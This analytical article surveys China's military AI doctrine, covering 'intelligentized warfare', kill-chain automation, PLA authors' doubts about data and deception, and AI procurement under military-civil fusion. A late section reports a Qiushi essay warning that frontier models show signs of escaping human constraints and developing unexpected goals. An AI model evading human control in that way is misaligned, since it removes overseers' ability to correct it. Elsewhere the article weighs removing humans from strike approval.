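# China's military AI doctrine: "intelligentized warfare" and the modernization of the People's Liberation Army

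## How AI became a goal of Chinese military modernization

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, with an army, a navy, an air force and a rocket force. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission, and Xi Jinping heads both the Party and the commission. Since the late 2010s, Chinese leaders have told the PLA to prepare for "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which artificial intelligence is used throughout sensing, command, weapons and supply. It is hard to establish how much of this the PLA has built, partly because China publishes little about its forces and they have seen little combat.

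Burke, Gunness and colleagues point out in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* that Chinese leaders have not sent the PLA into major combat for four decades. Its written concepts are therefore the best available guide to how it would fight. Party leaders supply a theory of war, the Central Military Commission turns the theory into strategic guidelines, and military scholars work out operations that fit them. A new term from party leaders thus matters more than a new term in most governments' speeches, because officers further down must give it a practical meaning.

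### The stages and the dates

PLA planners divide modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Stokes (2024) defines these terms in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment, such as a new jet fighter to replace an obsolete one. Informatization means linking that equipment through networks. In the 2000s, for example, PLA leaders prioritized a single electronic information system for the whole force, so that the services could share command and aim precision weapons together. Intelligentization means bringing in AI, along with big data and quantum computing. Stokes's examples include the FH-97A, an autonomous aircraft that China is developing to fly in a team with a crewed one.

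Informatization began as a response to the first Gulf War. According to Burke and colleagues, Chinese strategists studied American operations in that war and concluded that networked precision strikes were a revolution for which China was badly prepared. China revised its military guidelines in 1993, 2004 and 2015, each time giving information a larger role.

Xi set most of the target dates in his report to the Party Congress of October 2017 (English text hosted by the University of Southern California). The PLA was to "basically" achieve mechanization by 2020, "basically" complete its modernization by 2035, and become a world-class force by mid-century. In 2020 the leadership added a target date of 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. It also directed the PLA to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together instead of finishing one before starting the next.

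### AlphaGo and the 2017 AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), two professors who advised on China's AI plan called the win a "Sputnik moment" that made officials rethink their approach at once. That August the Central Military Commission's Joint Operations Command Center published an article arguing that AlphaGo had shown the "enormous potential" of AI in combat command, in working through plans and in decision-making. The American analyst Gregory Allen quotes the article in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

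Chinese military thinkers were more interested in AI for command than for weapons. A drone that steers itself replaces a pilot, but a program that out-plans a champion at a strategy game suggests that software might one day advise a general or do some of the general's work. Success at Go is weak evidence for this because, unlike in war, both players can see every stone and the rules stay fixed.

The civilian government acted the following year. China's State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the 2017 AI plan for short, came out in July with goals for three dates:

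| Date | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading throughout; China the main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

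Ding calculated that meeting the 2020 target alone would require the core industry to grow tenfold in three years. The drafters conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Very little of the plan is military. One of its six "focus tasks" concerns defence, and the State Council covers it in a single paragraph on military-civilian integration (the policy of letting the civilian and defence economies use each other's technology). Research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers are to coordinate regularly. AI is to support command, equipment and "military deduction" (simulating how operations would unfold), and defence technology is to flow back into civilian use. The paragraph contains no dates, sums of money or named weapons. Smart courts, logistics and care for the elderly also get a paragraph each. Elsewhere, defence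 appears in lists, such as one of fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025, which also includes medicine and agriculture.

This brevity makes the plan weak evidence of a military strategy, but it does not prove that the PLA cared little about AI, because a public document from the civilian cabinet is unlikely to describe weapons programmes. Ding judged economic benefit to be the "primary, immediate driving force" of China's AI policy, and noted that much of the policy was older than the plan. For example, a 2016 programme for strategic industries had already ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks.

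### From intelligent weapons to an intelligent military

The military goal can be traced through small changes in the wording of defence documents and Xi's speeches. The 2015 defence white paper used "intelligent" as one of several adjectives for new weapons, alongside long-range, stealthy and unmanned, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. At the 2017 Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to "speed up development of intelligent military", a short phrase in a long sentence about training and joint operations.

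The next white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2019), applied the adjective to war itself. It said that war was evolving towards its informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" ("intelligentized" is the closer translation). It also said that the PLA had not finished mechanization, urgently needed better informatization, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". In October 2022 Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

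Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policy body. He called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further work on the PLA's network information system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The purpose was to "gradually build an intelligent military system", in the translation given in Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese text uses 智能化 for "intelligent", the same word as in "intelligentized warfare". Xi tied the work to the current five-year plan.

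Over eleven years, the term "intelligentized" spread from weapons to the whole military system. Xi wanted to "speed up" in 2017 and 2022, but to build "gradually" in 2026. This change in wording is thin evidence of a change of mind, though it fits the rest of the 2026 speech, in which Xi asked for rigorous combat-oriented testing and closer supervision of major projects. The direction itself seems settled. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October essay on the course of military intelligentization in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to use, it forces changes in how they fight, often against the will of their commanders.

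### What Gregory Allen heard in 2018

Official texts show what leaders want people to read. Allen's report, published in February 2019 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds what Chinese officials and executives told him. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, attended diplomatic, military and investors' conferences, and met diplomats, heads of military AI research organizations, think-tank scholars and company executives. He drew sixteen judgments from this research, but concedes that any generalization about such a large and varied leadership is "inherently presumptuous". His evidence is also limited to what people were willing to tell a visiting American. Many of them spoke anonymously, and some had products to sell.

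Allen first concludes that China's leaders, including Xi, consider being at the forefront of AI critical to future military and economic power. The evidence for this is good. Besides the 2017 AI plan, Allen cites a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, a format that leaders reserve for high priorities. Allen also cites government spending on AI, with an estimate in the tens of billions of dollars, including spending by local governments.

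Allen found that the same leaders feared an arms race. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, publicly described AI as a threat to mankind that countries should work together to prevent. One official worried in private that states would attack more readily if they risked machines rather than soldiers. A senior PLA scholar favoured something like arms control for military AI, but doubted that it could work because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

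At the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission's General Office said China aimed to narrow the gap with advanced powers through a military revolution in information and "intelligent technology". Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms maker Norinco, said, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." Zeng expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025, and thought that an "AI cluster" might one day replace a human command structure. The National University of Defense Technology had meanwhile set up two research centres, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, each with more than 100 staff. The Chinese company Ziyan had sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed helicopter drone that it advertised as capable of autonomous strikes.

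Allen does not conclude that the talk of an arms race was insincere, since states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. The only possible sign of insincerity Allen saw was the narrow definition of autonomous weapons that China had offered at the United Nations. Zeng's speech deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it was an arms maker's forecast about its own market.

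Chinese officials believed that they had nearly caught up with the United States and that AI was now "a race of two giants". They also saw weaknesses in technical standards, software frameworks, top researchers and, above all, semiconductors. A Tsinghua University study counted 977 top researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. American firms designed most AI processors, and a Taiwanese firm manufactured them. In 2018 American export restrictions had brought the Chinese electronics company ZTE close to bankruptcy within weeks. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences cited that "disaster" before senior leaders as a reason to build domestic alternatives. According to Allen, the policy was therefore to keep buying abroad for the time being while working towards self-sufficiency.

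### The leapfrog argument

Why would a force that "lags far behind" expect to gain from a new technology which its richer rival is also developing? Allen's answer is that Chinese leaders see AI as a chance for "leapfrog development". The model is the mobile phone, which spread fastest in some countries that had few landlines. Applied to war, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. American military power rests on mature, expensive systems such as aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and precision munitions.
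2. Companies, politicians and services with a stake in those systems will defend their budgets, so the United States will overspend on upkeep and underspend on replacements.
3. The PLA has less to defend. Its budget tripled between 2007 and 2017, and its leaders already regard many of its platforms as obsolete.
4. AI makes possible cheap weapons that threaten the expensive ones. Allen's example is the long-range unmanned submarine as a weapon against carrier groups.
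5. The PLA can therefore adopt AI sooner, and threaten American forces without first having to match them.

It is unclear how far this argument is China's own. Allen cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, but the plan links "leapfrog development" to China's competitiveness in general, in a sentence that includes national security as one item among several. The evidence for the military version comes from Zeng Yi and one unnamed think-tank scholar.

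The argument depends most on its fourth step, where the analogy with phones is weakest. A mobile phone replaces a landline, but much of military AI depends on older equipment. Software that picks out targets, for example, needs sensors to supply data, networks to carry it and weapons to act on the result. Where AI complements older systems, the side with better sensors and networks gains more from it, so the American investment in them is an asset. The Chinese leadership appears to have partly accepted this, deciding in 2020 to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together rather than skip a stage. A cheap unmanned submarine is a better example of leapfrogging, since it could threaten a carrier without China owning an equivalent fleet, though it would still have to find the carrier.

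The second step is a prediction about American politics, and a country with a very large defence budget may be able to afford both its carriers and its drones. The third step weakens as the PLA buys more modern ships and aircraft, because it then has more to protect. Xi said in July 2026 that the PLA had become a much more modern force since 2012. Allen had already acknowledged that the PLA had some incentive to preserve old systems, though far less than the Americans did.

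A further, unstated premise is that the PLA can invent. Stokes observes that China could imitate or steal foreign technology in earlier stages, but that intelligentization requires new weapons and new ideas for using them, "a much more difficult task". Stokes lists obstacles including a shortage of skilled people, military bureaucracies that do not share with one another, and corruption.

Events since then have made the last of these look worse. In August 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. That left Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Party expelled both men in September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Observers cited in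 CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) thought that acting or unconfirmed officers filled many other senior posts. A purge probably makes officers cautious, and those in acting posts have little reason to risk their careers on an untried system, though it could in principle help a leapfrog by removing the patrons of old programmes.

Even a successful leap might not produce a lasting lead. The PLA scholar who spoke to Allen argued that arms control would fail because AI is cheap and spreads easily. Those qualities would also let a rival copy the advances of a military that had used AI to catch up quickly.

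### What later events have overtaken

Xi's speech of July 2026 shows that Allen's central judgment has held up well. Allen also expected China, within five years, to secure a lasting advantage in many markets for AI applications and at least narrow the gap in many kinds of semiconductor, barring a major change in American policy or a Chinese economic crisis. That forecast never had a fair test because American policy did change. By early 2024, Stokes was listing technology controls by the United States and its allies among the things that could hold the PLA back. The change also made it much harder for China to carry out its plan of buying foreign chips while developing domestic ones.

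Allen also described intelligentization as a stage beyond the current one. This was accurate in 2019 but stopped being so in 2020, when the leadership put all three stages on the same timetable. Zeng Yi had predicted that autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, but Stokes judged in February 2024 that none of the PLA's lethal power appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI".

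## How intelligentized warfare is supposed to work, and what PLA authors doubt

The PLA has never published an official doctrine of intelligentized warfare. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the PLA has released no guidance on its concepts for such a war and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Outsiders have to piece the doctrine together from writings that vary widely in authority.

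The Central Military Commission's strategic guidelines bind the whole force, but the public sees little of them beyond white papers and speeches. Textbooks rank next in authority. *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), from the PLA's National Defense University, shows what the PLA teaches its officers but does not bind them. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees the 2020 edition as a "decisive doctrinal turn" because it treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict, but this probably overstates the significance of a textbook.

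Essays in PLA Daily carry less weight. The newspaper is the leadership's main channel to the force, and its contributors range from brigade officers to professors. An essay there shows that an idea is respectable, but not that anyone has adopted it, and its author has reason to leave out embarrassing weaknesses. Specialists writing for each other in technical journals are franker about difficulties. Their papers are good evidence of what researchers are working on, but not of what units can do.

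The PLA is also unhappy with this literature. New regulations on "military theory", the body of thought meant to guide doctrine and force planning, took effect on 1 March 2026. According to *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026), the regulations are meant to tie research to problems that troops report and to test the results in exercises. Writers in PLA Daily said they were needed because existing work suffered from "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration".

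### Winning by breaking the enemy's system

PLA theorists see a modern military as a system of smaller systems: sensors, networks, command posts, weapons and supply. They see war as a contest between two such systems, won by the side whose system keeps working. Bresnick calls this "systems warfare" and describes it as central to China's theory of victory.

The method that follows from it is "system destruction". The PLA would blind the enemy's radars and satellites, jam or cut the links between units, and strike command posts, rather than sink ships and shoot down aircraft one at a time. An aircraft carrier with all its planes intact is of little use if its crew cannot find the enemy or receive orders. The idea suits a force that expects to face a stronger opponent. The PLA has worked along these lines since the 1990s, developing "trump card" weapons against weak points in American battle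 networks.

"Multi-domain precision warfare" is a newer version. The US Defense Department reported in 2022 that the PLA had begun discussing it in 2021 as a "core operational concept". The PLA would use big data and AI to quickly find the key vulnerabilities in the American system, then combine forces from several domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) to hit them precisely. AI is useful here first for analysis, because a large military has thousands of nodes and links, and the few that matter most change whenever the enemy reroutes its communications or moves a headquarters.

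The theory applies equally to the PLA, because if a force depends on a network to find the enemy's weak points, the enemy can attack that network. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng concede this in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (2026), a November essay in PLA Daily on how combat systems become intelligent. They write that an enemy could poison the data, cut the command links or fool the sensors, and that one failed node could spread its errors through the system's automatic decisions until the whole system collapses. They recommend spreading functions across many nodes and using software to isolate faults quickly.

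### The battlefield singularity

In *Battlefield Singularity*, published by CNAS, the American analyst Elsa Kania (2017) gave an early account of what the PLA wanted from AI. She drew on public Chinese sources, namely government plans, media reports, technical papers, patents, and articles by officers and military academics, so she could not examine secret programmes or judge how good the reported systems were. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of it.

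Kania identified five main uses:

- uncrewed vehicles and weapons, including swarms
- combining and analysing intelligence data
- war games, simulation and training
- attack, defence and command in information warfare
- advice to commanders

American planners had a similar list, but the PLA seemed unusually interested in simulation and in advice to commanders. Its lack of combat experience partly explains its interest in simulation. PLA writers interested in advice to commanders had studied Deep Green, an American research project of the mid-2000s that tried to generate options for a commander and predict the outcome of each.

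The report's title comes from a prediction by "certain PLA thinkers" that AI will speed up decisions on both sides until combat moves faster than a human mind can follow. They call this point a "singularity" on the battlefield. A human "in the loop", who approves each action, would then slow the force down, so commanders would move "on the loop", where they would supervise machines and keep ultimate authority without taking part in every decision.

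Parts of this already exist. Kania points out that ship-borne missile defences are highly automated because an incoming missile leaves no time for people to discuss a response. It is much less clear that a whole campaign could work this way. A missile defence system has one narrow task and a plainly hostile target, while a campaign also involves political aims, civilians and an enemy who may be trying to provoke a mistake. Kania did not think the PLA was about to adopt full autonomy. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, one of the PLA's senior science officials, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

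### AI in the kill chain

Most of the PLA's recent writing on AI is about speeding up the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. PLA authors often describe the aim as shortening the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a simple model of the cycle that each side in a fight repeats.

In January 2025 Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described one such scheme in PLA Daily. They called it "order-dispatch", in words that Chinese ride-hailing and delivery companies use for matching a customer's order to a driver. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organization RAND, translate the main passage. In a traditional strike, planners decide beforehand which aircraft or battery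 will attack which target. Under order-dispatch they do not:

1. Sensors find targets, and the system publishes a list of them in real time.
2. Decision support software estimates how well each available weapon could hit each target and how much damage it would do.
3. The software assigns the tasks itself.
4. It links the chosen units, whichever service they belong to, and coordinates their fire.

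The software would finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". Gao and Chen do not say here whether an officer must approve the strike.

That question matters more as the other steps get faster. Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in two and a half minutes. All the timings here are invented.

| Step | Staff working by hand | AI in every step but approval |
|---|---|---|
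| Find and identify the launcher | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Track it | 3 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Choose a weapon | 12 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Commander approves | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Send the order and fire | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
| **Total** | **30 minutes** | **3 minutes** |

When staff do the work by hand, approval takes a fifteenth of the total time, and skipping it would not help because the launcher would still be long gone before the strike. With AI, approval takes two-thirds of the total time and determines whether the strike succeeds. The strike arrives 30 seconds after the launcher leaves, but would arrive 90 seconds before it leaves if approval were skipped. The delay grows when there are many targets. If the system finds 40 launchers at once and one officer needs two minutes to approve each strike, the last approval comes after 80 minutes.

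A force could compromise by letting the weapon fire unless the officer objects within ten seconds. The strike would then take 70 seconds, but the officer would have only ten seconds to make a judgment that used to take two minutes. The pressure to remove the officer is weaker when the target is fixed, such as a runway, or when the missile's flight is so long that two minutes hardly matter. Commanders can also approve a class of targets in advance. Speed therefore forces humans out of only some kill chains, and the pressure is strongest when targets are mobile or numerous, as they would be in a war between the PLA and a modern opponent.

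Wang and colleagues doubt that AI can yet carry out the whole sequence. They consider the AI of late 2025 well suited to observing and orienting, such as picking out and classifying targets. But they found that it lacked the reliable model of how the world works, including cause and effect and the risks of an action, that deciding and acting require. AI has improved quickly since then, so this objection may already be weaker than PLA authors' doubts about data and deception.

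PLA writers also expect swarms of cheap drones, boats and submarines to divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm defences with their numbers. Major General Zeng Haiqing has described such swarms slipping through defences and then attacking all at once. Researchers are still working on basics such as how the machines keep formation and avoid collisions.

Other writers look beyond physical attack to "cognitive" operations, which target what the enemy's commanders, soldiers and public perceive and believe. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, put such operations at the core of advanced combat power in an article in the journal China Military Science, according to an August 2026 report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Zhu also wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. In another article in the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and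 the National University of Defense Technology more modestly proposed algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans.

### What the journals show

The broadest recent check on these ideas is a review by Wang and colleagues of more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It drew on 16 academic journals in which PLA researchers publish. Many journals did not provide full texts online, so the reviewers had only abstracts for some papers. They could not tell which papers mattered most, and they warn that academic work may not reflect what PLA units do.

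Most of the research concerned weapons, cooperation between weapons, and kill chains. Logistics came a distant second in number of studies but had more evidence of actual use. Army, navy and air force units had all reported using AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" of faster OODA loops and cooperating machines, and no concrete application of either.

Secrecy may explain part of this gap, since publicizing a smart warehouse reveals less of military value than publicizing a new targeting system. The gap may also have narrowed since the period the review covers. In January 2026, state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. But flying in formation during a test is much easier than fighting while an enemy jams the signals. Wang and colleagues treat swarms as a technology in development.

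### Data, officers and deception

Data is the most persistent worry. AI systems learn from examples, and the PLA has little recent combat experience to draw on. For a CSET report, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and most of the others came from the defence industry and civilian universities.

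Several authors feared that data from exercises would mislead a system, because exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Others pointed out that data from real battles would be hard to label, since nobody can be sure afterwards what was a decoy. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Authors also criticized Chinese sensors, data links that could not carry enough video, and weapons developed without common standards. Testing was another problem, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm, so both the drone and the swarm must be tested.

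These complaints matter more for systems warfare than for a single weapon, because the PLA's theory of victory requires sensors, networks and weapons from different services to work together under attack, and the authors doubted that they could. Most of them also thought the United States was ahead, but they generally wanted China to press on rather than show restraint. Some had an interest in describing shortages, since researchers and companies that identify a gap often hope for money to fill it.

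Two or three years later, the PLA authors in RAND's sample still lacked realistic data, especially for air combat and underwater operations. Their remedies included synthetic data and algorithms that learn from few examples. Synthetic data is cheap to produce, but it reproduces any misunderstandings its designers have about war.

Another concern is the PLA's officers. PLA leaders have long complained of "five incapables": many officers are poor at judging a situation, understanding what their superiors intend, making operational decisions, deploying forces, and dealing with the unexpected. AI may not make up for these weaknesses, because an officer who judges situations poorly is also badly placed to notice when an AI system's assessment is wrong. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that users must understand the limits of AI and ask it the right questions, because a model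 cannot take responsibility for what happens.

PLA authors also expect the enemy to attack the AI directly. An opponent could feed it false signals, maps and videos, or exploit hidden flaws in its software. The AI can also fail without being attacked. Writers worry about "hallucinations" (confident false statements) and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options that the system presents. Some fear errors so unlike human ones that no user would think to look for them. Two authors conclude that AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" instead of lifting it.

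### Escalation and loss of control

Wang and colleagues found very little about some dangers that Western specialists often discuss, including unintended escalation, AI acting outside human control, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology did warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention, but they had "an individual hegemonic country" in mind, evidently the United States.

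Bresnick had found nearly the opposite. Most of the scholars cited in the CSET report thought that AI and related technologies could harm strategic stability, for instance by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. Some feared that losing control of an AI system could itself cause escalation. The two studies sampled different groups of writers, so the contrast does not show that Chinese experts stopped worrying after 2022. Bresnick searched for articles with seven pairs of keywords, six of which combined AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", so the search was bound to find people who write about escalation. The journals in RAND's study, with titles such as Tactical Missile Technology and Control Theory and Applications, mostly publish work by engineers.

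Wang and colleagues could not say why PLA authors wrote so little about these risks. They suggest that PLA authors may not be interested, may discuss the risks in classified journals, or may believe the subject belongs to civilian experts.

The last explanation fits an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, published on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, is signed Qing Yuan. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also writes that intelligent command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict.

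jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that it may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Qing Yuan's essay is about global governance. It does not call for slower development, and its passage on military risks does not mention the PLA. The essay shows that the Party now tolerates, and perhaps wants, public discussion of AI escaping control, but it does not show that this fear affects what the PLA builds.

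The PLA Daily essay by Sheng, Liang and Song, published four days before Qing Yuan's, is better evidence of concern within the military press. They write that highly autonomous offensive weapons may lower the threshold for conflict, increase misjudgment and damage strategic stability, and they call for humans to keep final control. The subject has now appeared in the PLA's own newspaper, though one essay does not overturn a review of more than 100 articles.

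Their remedies are hard to reconcile with their ambitions. They want people to review decisions at set points in the chain, which brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. They want the system to hand over to a human whenever its confidence is low, but this offers no protection when an enemy's deception has made it confident in a wrong answer. They also want stability tests before any system enters service, but the AI they want would keep learning during a war and would soon differ from the version that passed.

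### Machine speed and centralized command

The PLA prefers to keep decisions at the top. Kania describes "skip-echelon command", in which senior officers bypass the levels below them to direct units, or even single weapons. Better communications made this easier. The practice reflects distrust of subordinates in a force whose first duty is loyalty to the Party.

Kania saw that this culture could make leaders either more or less willing to use AI. Leaders who distrust their junior officers might welcome a machine that does the officers' work. Or they might be as reluctant to delegate to software as to people, especially if it seemed to threaten the Party's authority. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party. Wang and colleagues found no PLA papers on making AI "politically reliable", perhaps because PLA authors assume that any military system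 will be.

According to Mayer, *Science of Military Strategy* decides in favour of centralized command, with AI used to speed up centralized decisions instead of delegating them. Mayer's commentary is short and cites a secondary source for this point, so the evidence is weak. The reading is still plausible, because if software can gather and sort reports from the whole front, a senior commander can personally control more of the battle.

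Sheng, Liang and Song recommend nearly the reverse. They argue that a command hierarchy in which reports go up and orders come down one level at a time is too slow for intelligentized war. They want commanders to concentrate on writing rules in advance that set when a unit may open fire, how far its authority extends and how it works with others. Many small "micro decision centres" would then sense, decide and act for themselves within those rules. The human would move from in the loop to on the loop and perhaps eventually out of it, but would still design the rules and have the final say.

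Delegating decisions to machines may threaten the Party's control less than it seems to. A lieutenant with freedom to act may interpret an order, hesitate or disobey, while a machine applies the rule that headquarters wrote. Headquarters therefore still controls how decisions are made, even when it doesn't make each one. A leadership that distrusts its officers could find it easier to give autonomy to machines than to them.

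But rules written before a war cover only what their writers foresaw, and the enemy will look for the cases they missed. Someone must then notice that the rules no longer fit and step in, which takes a working link to the machines and the judgment that the PLA finds lacking in many of its officers. Some of the scholars whom Bresnick read wanted more autonomy because they expected the enemy to jam those links. If that happens, the final arbiter at headquarters cannot reach the machine, and the PLA must have decided beforehand whether the machine should continue or stop.

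## How the PLA obtains civilian AI, and what it has to show

Commercial laboratories and universities develop most of China's best AI, but the PLA has traditionally bought its equipment from a small group of state-owned arms makers. These companies have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization needs, according to the CSET report *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). China's main policy for getting civilian technology into the PLA is military-civil fusion (军民融合).

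### Military-civil fusion and the dispute over its reach

The policy grew out of "civil-military integration", which Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978. Deng encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods too, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defence policy (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). Xi's version puts more weight on bringing civilian technology, and competition from civilian firms, into the defence sector.

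The main barrier was the procurement system. Only state-owned defence companies could bid for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually awarded these to a single supplier without competition. In November 2013 the Party leadership called for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research and production. China has since reformed procurement so that more firms can bid, but the results have been mixed, and state companies still face little competition for major weapons. Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but their goals for the defence sector appear unchanged.

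American officials have often described military-civil fusion as a policy that puts every Chinese company and university at the PLA's disposal. If so, selling an advanced chip to any Chinese buyer amounts to selling it to the PLA. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argue in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that the policy is not new, all-encompassing or unique to China.

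They are plainly right that the policy is not new, and they have a good case that it is not unique. McFaul and his co-authors took their term for outside suppliers, "nontraditional vendors", from an American advisory board that was trying to solve the same problem for the Pentagon. It is harder to settle whether the policy is all-encompassing. The Party can put pressure on any company in China, and a Chinese executive has less freedom to refuse than an American one. But the PLA advertises for technology, offers money and waits for bids, which suggests that it cannot simply take what it wants. The officials' fear is more justified about technology than about companies, because a firm that never works for the PLA may still sell a product that the PLA can buy through someone else.

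### From request to contract

To buy on the open market, a PLA buyer publishes a request, such as an open tender or a call for quotations. Companies and universities bid, and the buyer publishes an award notice listing the winner, up to three of the bidders and usually the price. Sometimes the PLA announces a purchase from a single supplier instead.

A supplier's first contract is often small, but doing it well may give the supplier access to contracts that the PLA never advertises, where weaker competition allows higher profits. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and some prestige. A young company may therefore have good reason to bid for a job that barely covers its costs.

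Many requests give the winner only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer from the short deadlines and small budgets that the PLA is testing prototypes and expects some to fail. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest firms. The PLA can still get a new firm's technology through an older contractor, for example by asking for a tool that runs on another company's AI model.

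### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were nontraditional vendors, companies that do not report state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did.

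The biggest winners were more familiar. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes military radars and other electronics, won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. State companies also won much larger contracts:

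| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more awards | Total stated value | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

In this group, nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but received only about a quarter of the money. The table excludes the more than 1,200 organizations that won a single contract, because the researchers did not check who owned them.

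The 2,090 awards with a stated value total only $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. That total is less than a thousandth of China's military spending in the same period. The number of awards grew from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their total value rose by 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues could not compare the full years because some notices from early 2023 were missing. They report a 16% increase in the number of awards, but their counts give 20%.

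Some "nontraditional" suppliers have close ties to the state. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital belonged to iFlytek, a company with a large role in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the sale. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, won six contracts. Its founder had been deputy director of a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Military-civil fusion is meant to produce successes like this, but this one depended on public money and a founder from the state arms industry.

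It is also unclear how much the policy contributed to the new vendors' success. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, when China's technology sector was growing fast. Any large buyer of AI in those years would have bought from more young private companies, regardless of government policy.

The universities pose a more immediate problem for foreign partners. Besides the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, the winners included Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong, both internationally known for AI research. East China Normal University won five contracts, one of them for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. An Australian register of Chinese universities' defence links had rated the university "low risk", so a foreign university that relied on the register would have had little warning.

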